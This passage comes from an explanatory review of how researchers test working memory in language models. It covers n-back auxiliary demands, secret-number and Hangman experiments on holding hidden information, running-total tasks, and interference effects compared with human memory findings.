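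The probabilities also suggest that Llama understood the task. For every n from 1 to 9, Llama assigned a higher probability to the answers for the instructed n than to those for any of the other nine rules, and the probability tended to fall as the rule got further from n. If Llama had mistaken 8-back for an easier task, the answers for that easier task should have been the most probable.

Llama did better when Hu and Lewis gave it more worked examples before the test, from 1-back up to 10-back. At 10-back, it then named the right letter 72% of the time, and 85% of its verdicts were correct. With the same correction as before, it found at least 51% of the letters it had to look for. The distance and the number of letters had not changed, so a fixed storage capacity does not explain the improvement.

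### What survives of the original claim

Performance still declines with n in models that appear to understand the task. Llama 3.1 70B does worse at 10-back than at 2-back even with the graded examples. Trouble with the instructions doesn't fully explain the decline in smaller models either. In a 2026 study of 15 open models, Gong showed the models correct earlier answers so that errors could not build up. Their d′ still fell with n, even though a rule other than the instructed one fitted the answers best in only 14 of 90 cases.

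The specific claim that models have a limit of about three, as people do, has much less support. On the same letter sequences, one model can reach its limit at 2-back and another well beyond 3-back, and examples can shift the limit.

*Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models* (Zhang, Jian and colleagues, 2024) reported that even larger models had considerable trouble with n-back tasks and that their scores depended on the prompting strategy. Hu and Lewis object that the study presented all the items at once, which makes different demands from the standard test, and did not control for whether the models understood the task. The effect of the prompts strengthens the second objection, because a better prompt can improve comprehension as well as memory.

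### Other demands that can lower a score

Understanding the instructions is only one auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf count neglecting such demands as a form of anthropocentric bias. Hu and Frank took the idea of auxiliary demands from research on children in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They distinguish a demanding test from a difficult one. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand that isn't arithmetic.

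Hu and Frank tested the same abilities in more and less demanding ways in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, for example, they showed a model "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence with "chairs", and asked which was more correct. The less demanding method was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it anything. For puzzles about number patterns, they compared having the model write out the answer with having it choose the answer from a list.

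The models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested. In one model with 7 billion parameters, the less demanding methods also detected abilities earlier in training. None of the tests measured working memory, but the result is a problem for anyone who ranks models by their n-back scores. If small models lose more points because of the instructions, they will rank lower even when their memory is just as good.

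In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a less demanding method to the spatial n-back task. They measured how strongly Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters favoured "m" over the dash, and checked how well this preference separated matches from non-matches under the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back rules. The preferences fitted 1-back best, whichever rule the prompt gave. On the 2-back and 3-back tasks, the models' preferences therefore followed the wrong rule, so the models were not just too cautious about saying "match".

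Gong had found that models from the same family usually followed the instructed rule, but he gave them three solved examples and used letters instead of grids. Either difference could explain the better result. A finding that a model "understands n-back" therefore applies only to the prompt and material tested.

The model also has to be able to read the material. Liang and colleagues showed the text-only model a single grid and asked for the row and column of the X. It was right 80.5% of the time with a 3 × 3 grid, which took up 26 tokens as text, and 55% of the time with a 7 × 7 grid, which took up 86. Yet models tended to do better at n-back with larger grids, perhaps because the X returned to the same place less often. Comparing two grids may also be easier for a model than giving coordinates. If so, the reading check had an auxiliary demand of its own, and some of the errors may not have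 been misreadings.

Tokens may also explain some of the trouble with the noise symbols in the ChatGPT study. Software that splits text into tokens can join a letter to the symbol beside it, so the same letter may reach the model as a different token each time it appears.

### Results from 2026

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave an n-back test to nine models and recruited 50 people for comparison. They tried four set-ups. The first was a plain prompt, the second told the model to simulate a human participant, and the third added that humans have limited memory and make mistakes. In the last, the model wrote notes in a store with four slots and then answered from the notes alone. Accuracy over 1-back to 3-back was 86.6% for people, and as follows for five of the models:

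| Model | Plain prompt | Simulate a person | Person with limited memory | Four-slot store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.1% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3 8B (without reasoning) | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.5% | 61.8% | 69.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.8% |

With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more accurate than the average person. These scores are averages over three levels, so they don't show whether the models still got worse from 1-back to 3-back. GPT-5.4 also scored lower than Qwen3 8B, a small open model, which casts doubt on the idea that n-back scores reflect a model's general intelligence.

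The two lowest scores probably have causes other than a shortage of memory. A model that had forgotten every letter could still guess and would be right much of the time, so forgetting can't explain a score of 0%. Qwen3 30B Instruct, which could repeat lists of 20 digits without error, may have misread the rules for responding or written its answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept. Llama 3.3 70B more than doubled its score when the prompt asked it to behave like a forgetful person, and did better still with only four slots for its notes. Neither change should have helped if a shortage of memory had caused its low score.

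### Checks to run before blaming memory

Anyone who wants to interpret a low n-back score can do the following:

1. **Start with 1-back and very short sequences.** If the model fails these, find out why before estimating a capacity.
2. **Ask which item the model compared.** Score its answers, or their probabilities, against the neighbouring rules as well as the instructed one.
3. **Plot accuracy by position in the sequence.** If it falls along the way, replace the model's earlier answers with correct ones and see whether it still falls.
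4. **Report d′ and the score for always giving the commoner answer.** Leave out the first n items, which have nothing to match.
5. **Vary the wording, the examples and the answer format with the same letters.** An estimate of capacity that changes with the prompt is partly a measure of the prompt.
6. **Count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.** Look at some of the raw replies, especially when a score is below chance.
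7. **Test whether the model can read a single item.** Use a question that is no harder than the comparison in the main test.

Preparing a model the way experimenters prepare human participants is not always the fairest option. Hu and Lewis used short practice sequences with feedback, as experimenters do with people. After this practice, Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 62% of the time at 3-back, compared with 93% after a single long example.

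A tester can also give too much help. When Hu and Lewis had the models write out the last n letters before each comparison and label each one by how many steps back it appeared, even the weakest model improved greatly. They included these results only for comparison, because people in an n-back test would not have time to recite the letters at every step.

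## Check that the task requires holding information

A model can follow the n-back instructions perfectly without needing working memory, because every letter stays in its input. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that such tests measure how a model uses its context window, not whether it can hold a letter in working memory.

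*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2001 experiment in which adults found chains of arithmetic much harder when they had to recall the numbers from a memorised list than when they could read them on a screen. The extra difficulty came from holding the numbers in memory. An n-back test that leaves every letter in view has only the easier condition, so it can't measure that extra difficulty.

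To create the harder condition, an experimenter must make the model depend on information its input does not contain. Some researchers have asked models to choose a secret, and others have asked for totals that are not in the prompt.

### Thinking of a number

Huang and colleagues told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. Each conversation then contained the same acknowledgement that the model had thought of a number, followed by one question such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations.

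No single answer can show whether the model had a number. But suppose that it fixes one before the question arrives and answers honestly. It will then say "yes" to 4 exactly when its number is 4, so the probability of a "yes" to 4 equals the probability that it picked 4. The same is true of the other numbers, and since the model picks exactly one of them,

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(picked 1) + … + P(picked 10) = 1

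The "yes" rates still sum to 1 if the model picks some numbers more often than others. For example, if it picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest, the rates for those two numbers are 0.6 and 0.4.

Eleven of the 17 models had sums below 0.05, so they answered "no" to almost every number. Either they were not holding a number or they did not answer honestly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models judged how likely a guess was to be right. Each guess had a one in ten chance, so "no" was the safer answer. But the user had also asked the model not to reveal its number, and a "yes" would reveal it. That instruction makes a sum of zero weaker evidence against a hidden number.

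A sum near 1 does not prove that a model had a number either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, which is within sampling error of 1, while two other versions had sums of 0. Of the 1.085, 0.605 came from the number 7 and another 0.2 from 6. People picking a number also tend to favour 7, so a model trained on human writing might say "yes" to 7 because it is a popular choice, without having chosen a number.

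Huang and colleagues also varied the range. If a model had fixed a number and answered honestly, its "yes" rates for all the numbers would sum to 1 for every range. When GPT-4o had to think of a number from 1 to 3, the sum was 2.18, so it said "yes" to a given number 73% of the time on average. The sum was 2.03 for numbers up to 9 and only 0.08 for numbers up to 20. Reluctance to reveal the number can't explain the sums above 1, so they are the best evidence in the experiment that GPT-4o was deciding afresh each time.

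### Could stored activations carry the choice?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why a game like this could hardly have turned out otherwise. The internal state of a model with fixed parameters depends only on the tokens it has processed. If the instruction and the acknowledgement are the same in every conversation, the model is in the same state at the end of each, so it cannot have chosen 3 in one and 7 in another. Any difference has to arise later, when the software picks the next token at random from the model's probabilities.

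Shkolnikov tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. They could stick to a secret choice very reliably once there was one, but here it was written in their input.

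The key-value cache can't contain a choice that the text doesn't determine, because the software can delete the cache and compute it again from the same text. The cache could in principle encode a number that the model never wrote, and an attention head could read it at a later token, but the text would still determine that number. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, and a conversation continues only because the software supplies the earlier messages again.

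A model could still have a hidden number that followed from the text, for example if it always settled on 7. At a setting that made its answers much less random, GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 about 90% of the time and rarely to anything else, which is close to what such a model would do. These answers alone don't show whether GPT-4o had settled on 7 before the question or worked it out when asked. To find out, researchers would have to find the number inside the model before the question and replace it, as Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant".

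There is some evidence that models commit to an answer late. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models whose input contained two sources supporting different answers, and tried to predict from the models' internal activity which source they would follow. In a Qwen model, the predictions were almost perfect while the answer was forming, but much less accurate at the end of the prompt. Choosing between two sources is a different task from thinking of a number, so this is only weak evidence about the number game.

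### Contradictions about a secret object

In another game, Huang and colleagues told the model to think of an object and then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects in size, length, weight, density or hardness. A game ended when none of the 60 objects on their list fit all the answers. For example, the model might answer that its object was heavier than an elephant and later that it was lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered about 75 questions on average before contradicting itself, and completed all 250 in 27 of its 200 games.

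A player with an object in mind only has to compare it with the one in the question. A player without one has to check each answer against all the earlier answers, which gets harder as the game goes on. The contradictions are therefore consistent with GPT-4o having no object in mind. But Huang and colleagues also ran games in which they named the object at every step, so the model had nothing to hold. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79% of these games, compared with 86.5% of the original games. When they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects, it contradicted itself in 72.5%.

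Huang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is keeping the object in mind. But their own control suggests that most of the contradictions have another cause, such as occasional mistakes in comparing two objects. If one answer in 200 were contradictory, about 70% of 250-question games would contain at least one contradiction. A person would probably make such mistakes occasionally too.

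### Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had language models choose the secret word in Hangman, which the other player guesses letter by letter. A reasoning model may well choose a word in its private reasoning trace, but standard chat services discarded the trace before the next turn. In a demonstration on 25 November 2025, the summary of Gemini 3's reasoning gave the secret word as GALAXY. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini said no, and the new summary gave the word as JUNGLE. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed to play, and all three models admitted when challenged that they had no fixed word.

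To measure this, Baldelli and colleagues let a game run for four turns and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, one of five that fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four. Because the copies were separate, an answer in one could not influence the others.

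They tested four open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B and Qwen3 32B and 235B, in 50 games per condition. They also ran a medical version in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The pass rates of the four models ranged as follows:

| What the model received besides the public conversation | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
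| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The note usually used fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. Memory systems that search the earlier conversation did not help in Hangman because the word had never appeared there. In the medical version, the low scores of 16% and 18% with private memory both came from Qwen3 32B, which tended to reveal the illness. Baldelli and colleagues counted this as a failure.

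They also offer a proof that no model can play properly if its only input is the public conversation. Suppose JUNGLE and RHYTHM both fit the conversation so far, and the player asks whether the word contains a U. The right answer is "yes" for JUNGLE and "no" for RHYTHM. Such a model has the same probability of answering "yes" in both cases, so it cannot reliably be right in both.

The proof shows only that such a model can't keep to whichever of the two words it might have been assigned. A model that always chose "planet" could still answer every question consistently, and a player who didn't know about the habit would notice nothing wrong. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, yet it passed only 12% of games without private memory. The experiment therefore adds to the proof by showing that these models seldom arrived at the same word each time they needed it, although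 they could have.

### Keeping a running total

Hou and colleagues tested whether models can keep score without writing anything down. In one of their items, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and another 3. The model has to give Leo's final score, which is 12. The prompt contains every starting score and every update, but none of the totals in between.

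The core test had 60 such items with three, five or seven updates. The experimenters cut off each reply after 16 tokens to leave little room for written steps, and gave credit only if the reply contained exactly one whole number. The 18 models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2. Together they got 84.9% of separate single-update sums right, but only 31.7% of the core items. When the experimenters allowed 512 tokens and asked for written steps, the score on the core items rose to 88.0%. Without written steps, accuracy fell to 0.8% on lists with 100 updates.

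It would be easy to take the 31.7% as a measure of how much the models can hold, but the results for individual models show why it isn't one:

| Model | 16 tokens | Same prompt, 512 tokens | 512 tokens and a request for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36 of 60 | 35 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 of 60 | 35 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
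| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

(With 512 tokens, the experimenters counted the last number in the reply as the answer.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 because the 16-token limit cut off all 60 of its replies. With the same prompt and more room, it got every item right. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that one of the more capable models in the study couldn't keep track of a total. The perfect score doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 can do this without writing out steps, because its longer replies all contained several numbers and probably included written steps. A more informative result comes from 30 similar items in a more casual wording, still with a 16-token limit. Sonnet 4.5 got 27 right and had three replies cut off. It got none right with the original wording of those items.

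The reply limit does not explain the whole gap. Four models accounted for nearly all the improvement from allowing longer replies, and the other 14 still got only 39% of the core items right. GPT-4.1 mini gave short answers even when it had room for longer ones, and answered perfectly only when the prompt asked for steps. In another set of items, Hou and colleagues applied the updates only to people the question didn't ask about, so the answer was a starting score. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 of these right, but only 4 of 60 when the updates affected the answer. It could find the right person and give the answer in the right form, so the updates must have caused most of its errors.

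Even so, a model can get these items right without holding a running total. Leo's final score is his starting score plus all his gains and losses, in any order, so a model could ignore the list until it reaches the question and then add everything up. Hou and colleagues accept that final answers cannot show which method a model used. They cite work suggesting that three open models, in a task about objects in boxes, collected the relevant information at the question instead of updating as they went along. Either method requires the model to combine several numbers within a single pass, which is more than the n-back task demands. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 made few errors on items with up to seven updates, but it got only 21 of 140 right when there were ten or more.

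### Whether written steps count as working memory

Written steps improved the results of all 18 models in this test, so a verdict on a model's working memory depends heavily on whether those steps count as part of it. Huang and colleagues say the steps don't count. They regard them as a way around the limitation, and compare them to a calculator, which makes arithmetic easy but doesn't stop schools from testing whether children can add.

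In their third experiment, they told models to think of four numbers, then to duplicate, move and remove numbers in a long series of steps, and finally to name the one left over and one they had set aside earlier. The steps guarantee that these two numbers are equal. Without writing out their work, nine of eleven models succeeded less than 6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, succeeded in all 150 trials. But it could have chosen the four numbers after the last instruction and worked through the whole series then, so it did not need to keep anything in mind while the instructions arrived.

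However, there is a reasonable argument for counting a model's private text as part of its working memory. Baddeley and Hitch's theory includes silent repetition, a form of talking to oneself, in human working memory. Similarly, a model produces its private reasoning trace in words and can use it for the task at hand. Baldelli and colleagues' private note is a stronger case, since the model can revise it as the game proceeds, and removing it makes the model fail. This is good evidence for a role claim about the model together with its note.

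A reasoning trace is only partly like silent repetition. People lose inner speech within seconds unless they keep repeating it, while a trace can run to thousands of tokens without fading. If the trace counts as working memory, the human limit of about four chunks does not apply to it. Researchers can reasonably study a model either in a single pass or with its written steps, but they have to specify which. It would be inconsistent to credit a model with working memory because it solved a problem in writing and then cite its score without writing as the capacity of that memory.

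The choice matters more now because companies have changed what models receive. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, lists models that keep the private reasoning from earlier turns by default, including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models. Sonnet 4.5 discards it. OpenAI has also made earlier reasoning available by default since GPT-5.6. These are settings for programmers, and the companies' chat products may work differently.

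With retained reasoning, a model can privately write "my number is 4" and read it when the question comes. The number can then differ between conversations, and an honest model's "yes" rates should sum to 1. The model should also do much better at Hangman, as the open models did. But the secret would be in the model's input, hidden only from the user, so the objection to the n-back task would apply again. The experimenter has to know everything the model receives, including text hidden from the user, before interpreting such a test.

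The newest models are also harder to test without written steps. Anthropic does not allow programmers to turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, although these models may skip it on simple requests. OpenAI rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra with no reasoning. Outside researchers can therefore usually measure only how these models perform with the help of their private written reasoning.

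## Compare the model's errors with human errors

A model that understands a task and has to hold information to do it may still fail for different reasons than a person would. Researchers can check this with signature tests like those Völter and colleagues gave to chimpanzees. Interference is a good signature to look for in language models because psychologists have studied it in people for about a century.

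### Overwriting the same value

In *Unable to Forget*, Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun gave models a long stream of pairs such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger". Each category, or *key*, kept receiving new values, and the updates to different keys came in shuffled order. The model then had to give the latest value of every key. If "visual art" went from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat, the answer was Basquiat, and the two older values could only cause proactive interference. The main experiment used 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each. The tests ended in May 2025.

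Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. The medium-sized models started at 100%, but all except one had dropped to 0% by 400 updates. The largest models' accuracy fell more slowly.

Most wrong answers were older values of the right key. They tended to come from just before the final value when there were few updates, and from much further back when there were more. Under the heaviest loads, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. The older values, like lure errors in the n-back task, suggest that the models had kept some trace of what came before.

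More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept its length the same. Every stream had 46 keys with 125 or 350 values each, and they varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. Neither input length nor the number of outdated values per key can explain this drop, because both were the same in the two cases. Wang and Sun conclude that the keys compete for a limited resource. Another possibility is that models mix up the keys when they write a long list of answers.

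The gradual decline also depends on the order of the updates. When Wang and Sun presented them in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately set aside material when told to forget it. Wang and Sun tried to get the same effect in models by inserting an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a key. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the wrong answers now clustered around the instruction's position. In another version, the models first had to output the location of the answer. They correctly placed it at the end, but were no better at retrieving it.

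A fake conversation worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a user's question about the current values, made-up answers from an assistant, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. All the old values were still in the input, so a lack of room to store them can't have been the whole problem. The model could give more weight to the newer values when the text marked them off effectively.

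### What people do with outdated material

Wang and Sun contrast the models' steady decline with a plateau in people, whose recall gets worse at first but then hardly suffers from further updates. They attribute the plateau to people's ability to detach outdated items from working memory. They cite Oberauer and Vockenberg's *Updating of working memory* (2009), in which participants remembered several letters or spatial patterns and replaced them up to 20 times per trial. But the participants must have kept some trace of where old items had been, because they updated faster when an old item returned to its former location than when it appeared somewhere else.

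The plateau may well be real, but the comparison is loose. A stream of 46 keys with 400 values each contains 18,400 pairs, which would take a person about five hours to read at one pair per second. A fairer test would give people and models the same short streams, with only a few keys.

Treating resistance to proactive interference as a measure of working memory, as Wang and Sun do, is also a problem. They point out that people with a larger working memory capacity resist it better. But Oberauer and Bartsch (2023), in *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?*, treat proactive interference as a sign that people are drawing on long-term memory, and regard working memory itself as protected from it. In one of their earlier experiments, participants had to remember pairs of words and objects. Reusing the same words and objects from trial to trial did not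 impair memory for two or three pairs, but it did for larger sets, presumably because working memory could not hold them all. By this reasoning, a model that keeps giving outdated values is more like a person searching long-term memory than one whose working memory is full.

### Asking for the first value instead

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used the same kind of stream but asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Asking for the first value tests for retroactive interference, because later values can interfere with recalling it. The streams were identical in both conditions, so any difference in results must come from which value the model had to find.

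Thirty-nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had complete results. Their average accuracy on each key's first value was 96.0% when the key appeared 50 times, 72.9% at 100 appearances, 45.5% at 200 and 24.6% at 300. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% at three appearances to 3% at 300.

To summarise each model's results, Chattaraj and Raj plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of presentations and measured the area under the curve. A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher for first values than for latest values, although the gap varied enormously:

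| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 178.3 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 tied for the top rank on first values but ranked 35th on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that transformers favour early text because every later position can draw on it. *Learning to Forget* (2026) also attributes the problem to the design of transformers, which it says has no way to selectively inhibit outdated entries. But Chattaraj and Raj say they tested only transformers, so the result for Opus 4.5 suggests that a transformer can avoid a large bias.

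Chattaraj and Raj say that in people, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than old material disrupts memory of new, so the models show the reverse of the human pattern. The human pattern holds mainly when the test comes soon after learning. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026), participants studied two lists of word pairs, in which "knee" might go with "bone" in the first list and "bend" in the second. The second list impaired recall of the first on an immediate test, but not about a day later. Wrong answers taken from the first list, a sign of proactive interference, were more common after the delay.

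The immediate test is the more natural comparison because no time passes for a model between the stream and the question. Models and people differ on that test, but a comparison with people tested a day later could show a partial match.

### Is there a single capacity?

Wang and Sun base their claim of a single limit on the similar declines in accuracy they found when they added updates, added keys or made the values longer. The effect of longer values resembles a well-known effect in people, who recall fewer long words than short ones. When each value grew from one word to ten, every model's accuracy fell below 40%, and at forty words it was under 5% for nearly all.

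A constant error rate per word could explain those figures without a shared resource. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each word right, however many words there are, and an answer counts as correct only if every word is right. Its accuracy will be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with ten words and 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, with forty.

Chattaraj and Raj argue against a single capacity. If there were one, models that recall first values well should also recall latest values well, but the two scores correlated at only 0.21. With 39 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.11 and 0.49. But a weak correlation does not rule out a shared capacity, as Schmiedek and colleagues argued about tests in people. Chattaraj and Raj accept that one process with two bottlenecks could have produced their results.

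Some of their scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5 has the same score as o1 for first values, although at 300 presentations it got 38% right and o1 got 100%. With linear interpolation between the tested loads, a model that ends at 38% can score at most about 182. Llama 3.2 3B got 0% of first values right with three presentations and 76% with 300. Interference can't explain that improvement, so the low score probably reflects trouble with the instructions or the answer format.

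The two studies also disagree about model size. Among 30 open models, Wang and Sun found that larger ones resisted proactive interference better. Size and context window together explained 26% of the differences, and only size had a significant effect. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the differences in scores for first values but only 6% for latest values, which was not significant. They suggest the results differ because their sample had more *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Another likely reason is that many of their size figures are estimates, because companies don't publish the sizes of those models. They list GPT-5 nano with the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5, although it is probably far smaller, judging by its name. Wang and Sun left out models with unpublished sizes, which makes their result on size more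 trustworthy.

The errors also differ between the studies. Under heavy loads, the models in Wang and Sun's study increasingly answered with values that had never appeared, but such answers made up only 0.2% of the errors on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's study. With few updates, the wrong answers in Wang and Sun's study were values from just before the final one, whereas those in Chattaraj and Raj's study came mostly from the start of the stream.

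Chattaraj and Raj also compared the errors on the two questions and found that about 51% of errors on first values were missing answers, compared with 43% on latest values. They take this as a sign that models lose first values but confuse latest values with older ones. The difference is fairly small, and a model that has to list 46 answers may leave some out for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Counting matches and mismatches

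Interference is only one of the error patterns that can be compared. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and two small open models for seven memory effects found in people. In most of the tests, the model read a list of words or of facts such as "The lawyer is in the park", and then had to say whether each test item had been on the list.

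| Change or test | People | GPT-4.1 | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list | Worse recall, but little or no effect in well-controlled recognition tests | Worse recognition | Match |
| One item repeated | Recognition of the others unaffected | No significant effect on the others | Match |
| More facts about each person and place (the *fan effect*) | More errors | Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% | Match |
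| Nonsense in place of real words | Fewer correct "yes" answers and more false alarms | The same, but only slightly | Mismatch |
| Position in a 12-word list | Better recall at both ends, with a flatter curve in recognition | Perfect at every position | Mismatch |
| Related word that was not on the list | Often falsely remembered | Accepted 11.4% of the time, against 5.3% for new words in general | Match |
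| Generalising to related items | Flexible | Partly flexible | Match |

The tally is five matches and two mismatches, but at least three of the verdicts could reasonably change. GPT-4.1 took a recognition test, and people show little or no effect of list length in controlled recognition tests, so the first row looks more like a mismatch. Nonsense words affected the model in the same direction as they affect people. A model that gets every word right can't show an effect of position, so that result is better described as undecided. The false memories are a weak match because the two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, never accepted the related word.

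The fan effect is more informative, because Cao and colleagues looked at where the errors came from. In a longer version of the test, each object was paired with 1 to 20 locations, and the false items were new combinations of objects and locations from the list. As the number of locations rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4.1 still recognised the true facts (97.0% correct at 1 and 98.8% at 20), but its false alarms to the new combinations rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The additional errors came from accepting new combinations of familiar parts, not from losing the facts.

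ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human cognition, implies that evidence for the true facts weakens as each object acquires more associations. *Global-matching* theories of memory, in which people compare a test item with everything they studied, predict instead that false combinations will seem more familiar. GPT-4.1 fits the second prediction. The human data are less clear, because false alarms rose in both of the human experiments that Cao and colleagues used for comparison, but recognition of true facts also fell in one of them.

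*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) had already found a fan effect in language models, whether the associations came from the prompt or from the training data. Cao and colleagues caution that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

### When a model makes too few errors

Newer models can make so few errors that comparing them with human errors is hard. Wang and colleagues gave n-back tests to nine models and 50 people in 2026, and also used nine other memory tests. With a plain prompt, the models were generally close to perfect. All nine could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. This mismatch matters more than a similar-looking curve on some other test when judging the broad claim that models share human memory limits.

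When the models had to answer from the four-slot store, as in the n-back test, their distribution of scores came much closer to the human one on several tests, including digit span. Telling the models to act like a forgetful person was much less effective.

The individual errors still differed. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models told to act forgetful and 94% for models with the four-slot store. Forgetful models usually repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed, so 87% of their wrong answers had the right length, compared with 55% for people. Models with the store often cut the list short. Recording only the longest list each could repeat would have missed these differences.

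### Which patterns are diagnostic?

A match supports the claim that a model remembers as people do only if the pattern would be less likely otherwise. One can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

P(pattern, if the process is human-like) ÷ P(pattern, if it is not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of human-like systems and 90% of other systems get worse as similar items accumulate. A model that shows this pattern is then a match, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and a dozen independent matches of this kind would together give a ratio of less than 2. A single pattern that 80% of human-like systems and 10% of others produce would give a ratio of 8, so a count of matches can mislead. A mismatch is strong evidence against the claim only if a human-like system would almost certainly have shown the pattern.

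Psychologists face a similar choice when they test theories of human memory. In *Benchmarks for Models of Short Term and Working Memory* (2018), Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues complained that theorists tend to pick the findings they know best or can already explain. The sixteen researchers, who held differing views, listed findings that a theory should explain and rated their priority from A to C. To be listed, a finding had to be reproducible, hold across different materials and methods, and help to decide between theories.

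Choosing effects from such a list before running a test would make it harder to report only those where the model matches people. But the list was designed for theories of human memory, and a finding that distinguishes two of these theories may not distinguish either from how a transformer works.

General susceptibility to interference, where similar information disrupts recall, is probably weak evidence that a model's memory works like a human's. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by other text. Further facts about the same people disrupted recall much more than meaningless filler did. Janik thought this might happen because a transformer finds relevant text by similarity, and two facts about Paul are similar. Any other system that searches by similarity should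 have the same weakness. Chimpanzees also confuse similar memories, so the pattern is not unique to people.

Better recall for the beginning and end of a list looks more distinctive, and GPT-J showed this pattern too. Janik argued that the model had mostly learned it from human writing, which may reflect how our memories work. One piece of evidence was that a much smaller model encoded word positions in the same way but did not favour recent facts.

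However, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, produced the pattern without any human prose. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. When GPT-2 models had to do both, they recalled the middle worst. Human writing may still contribute to the pattern in models trained on it, but it isn't necessary. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports the same two effects in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Because such different systems produce this curve, finding it in both a model and a person is weak evidence that they share a process.

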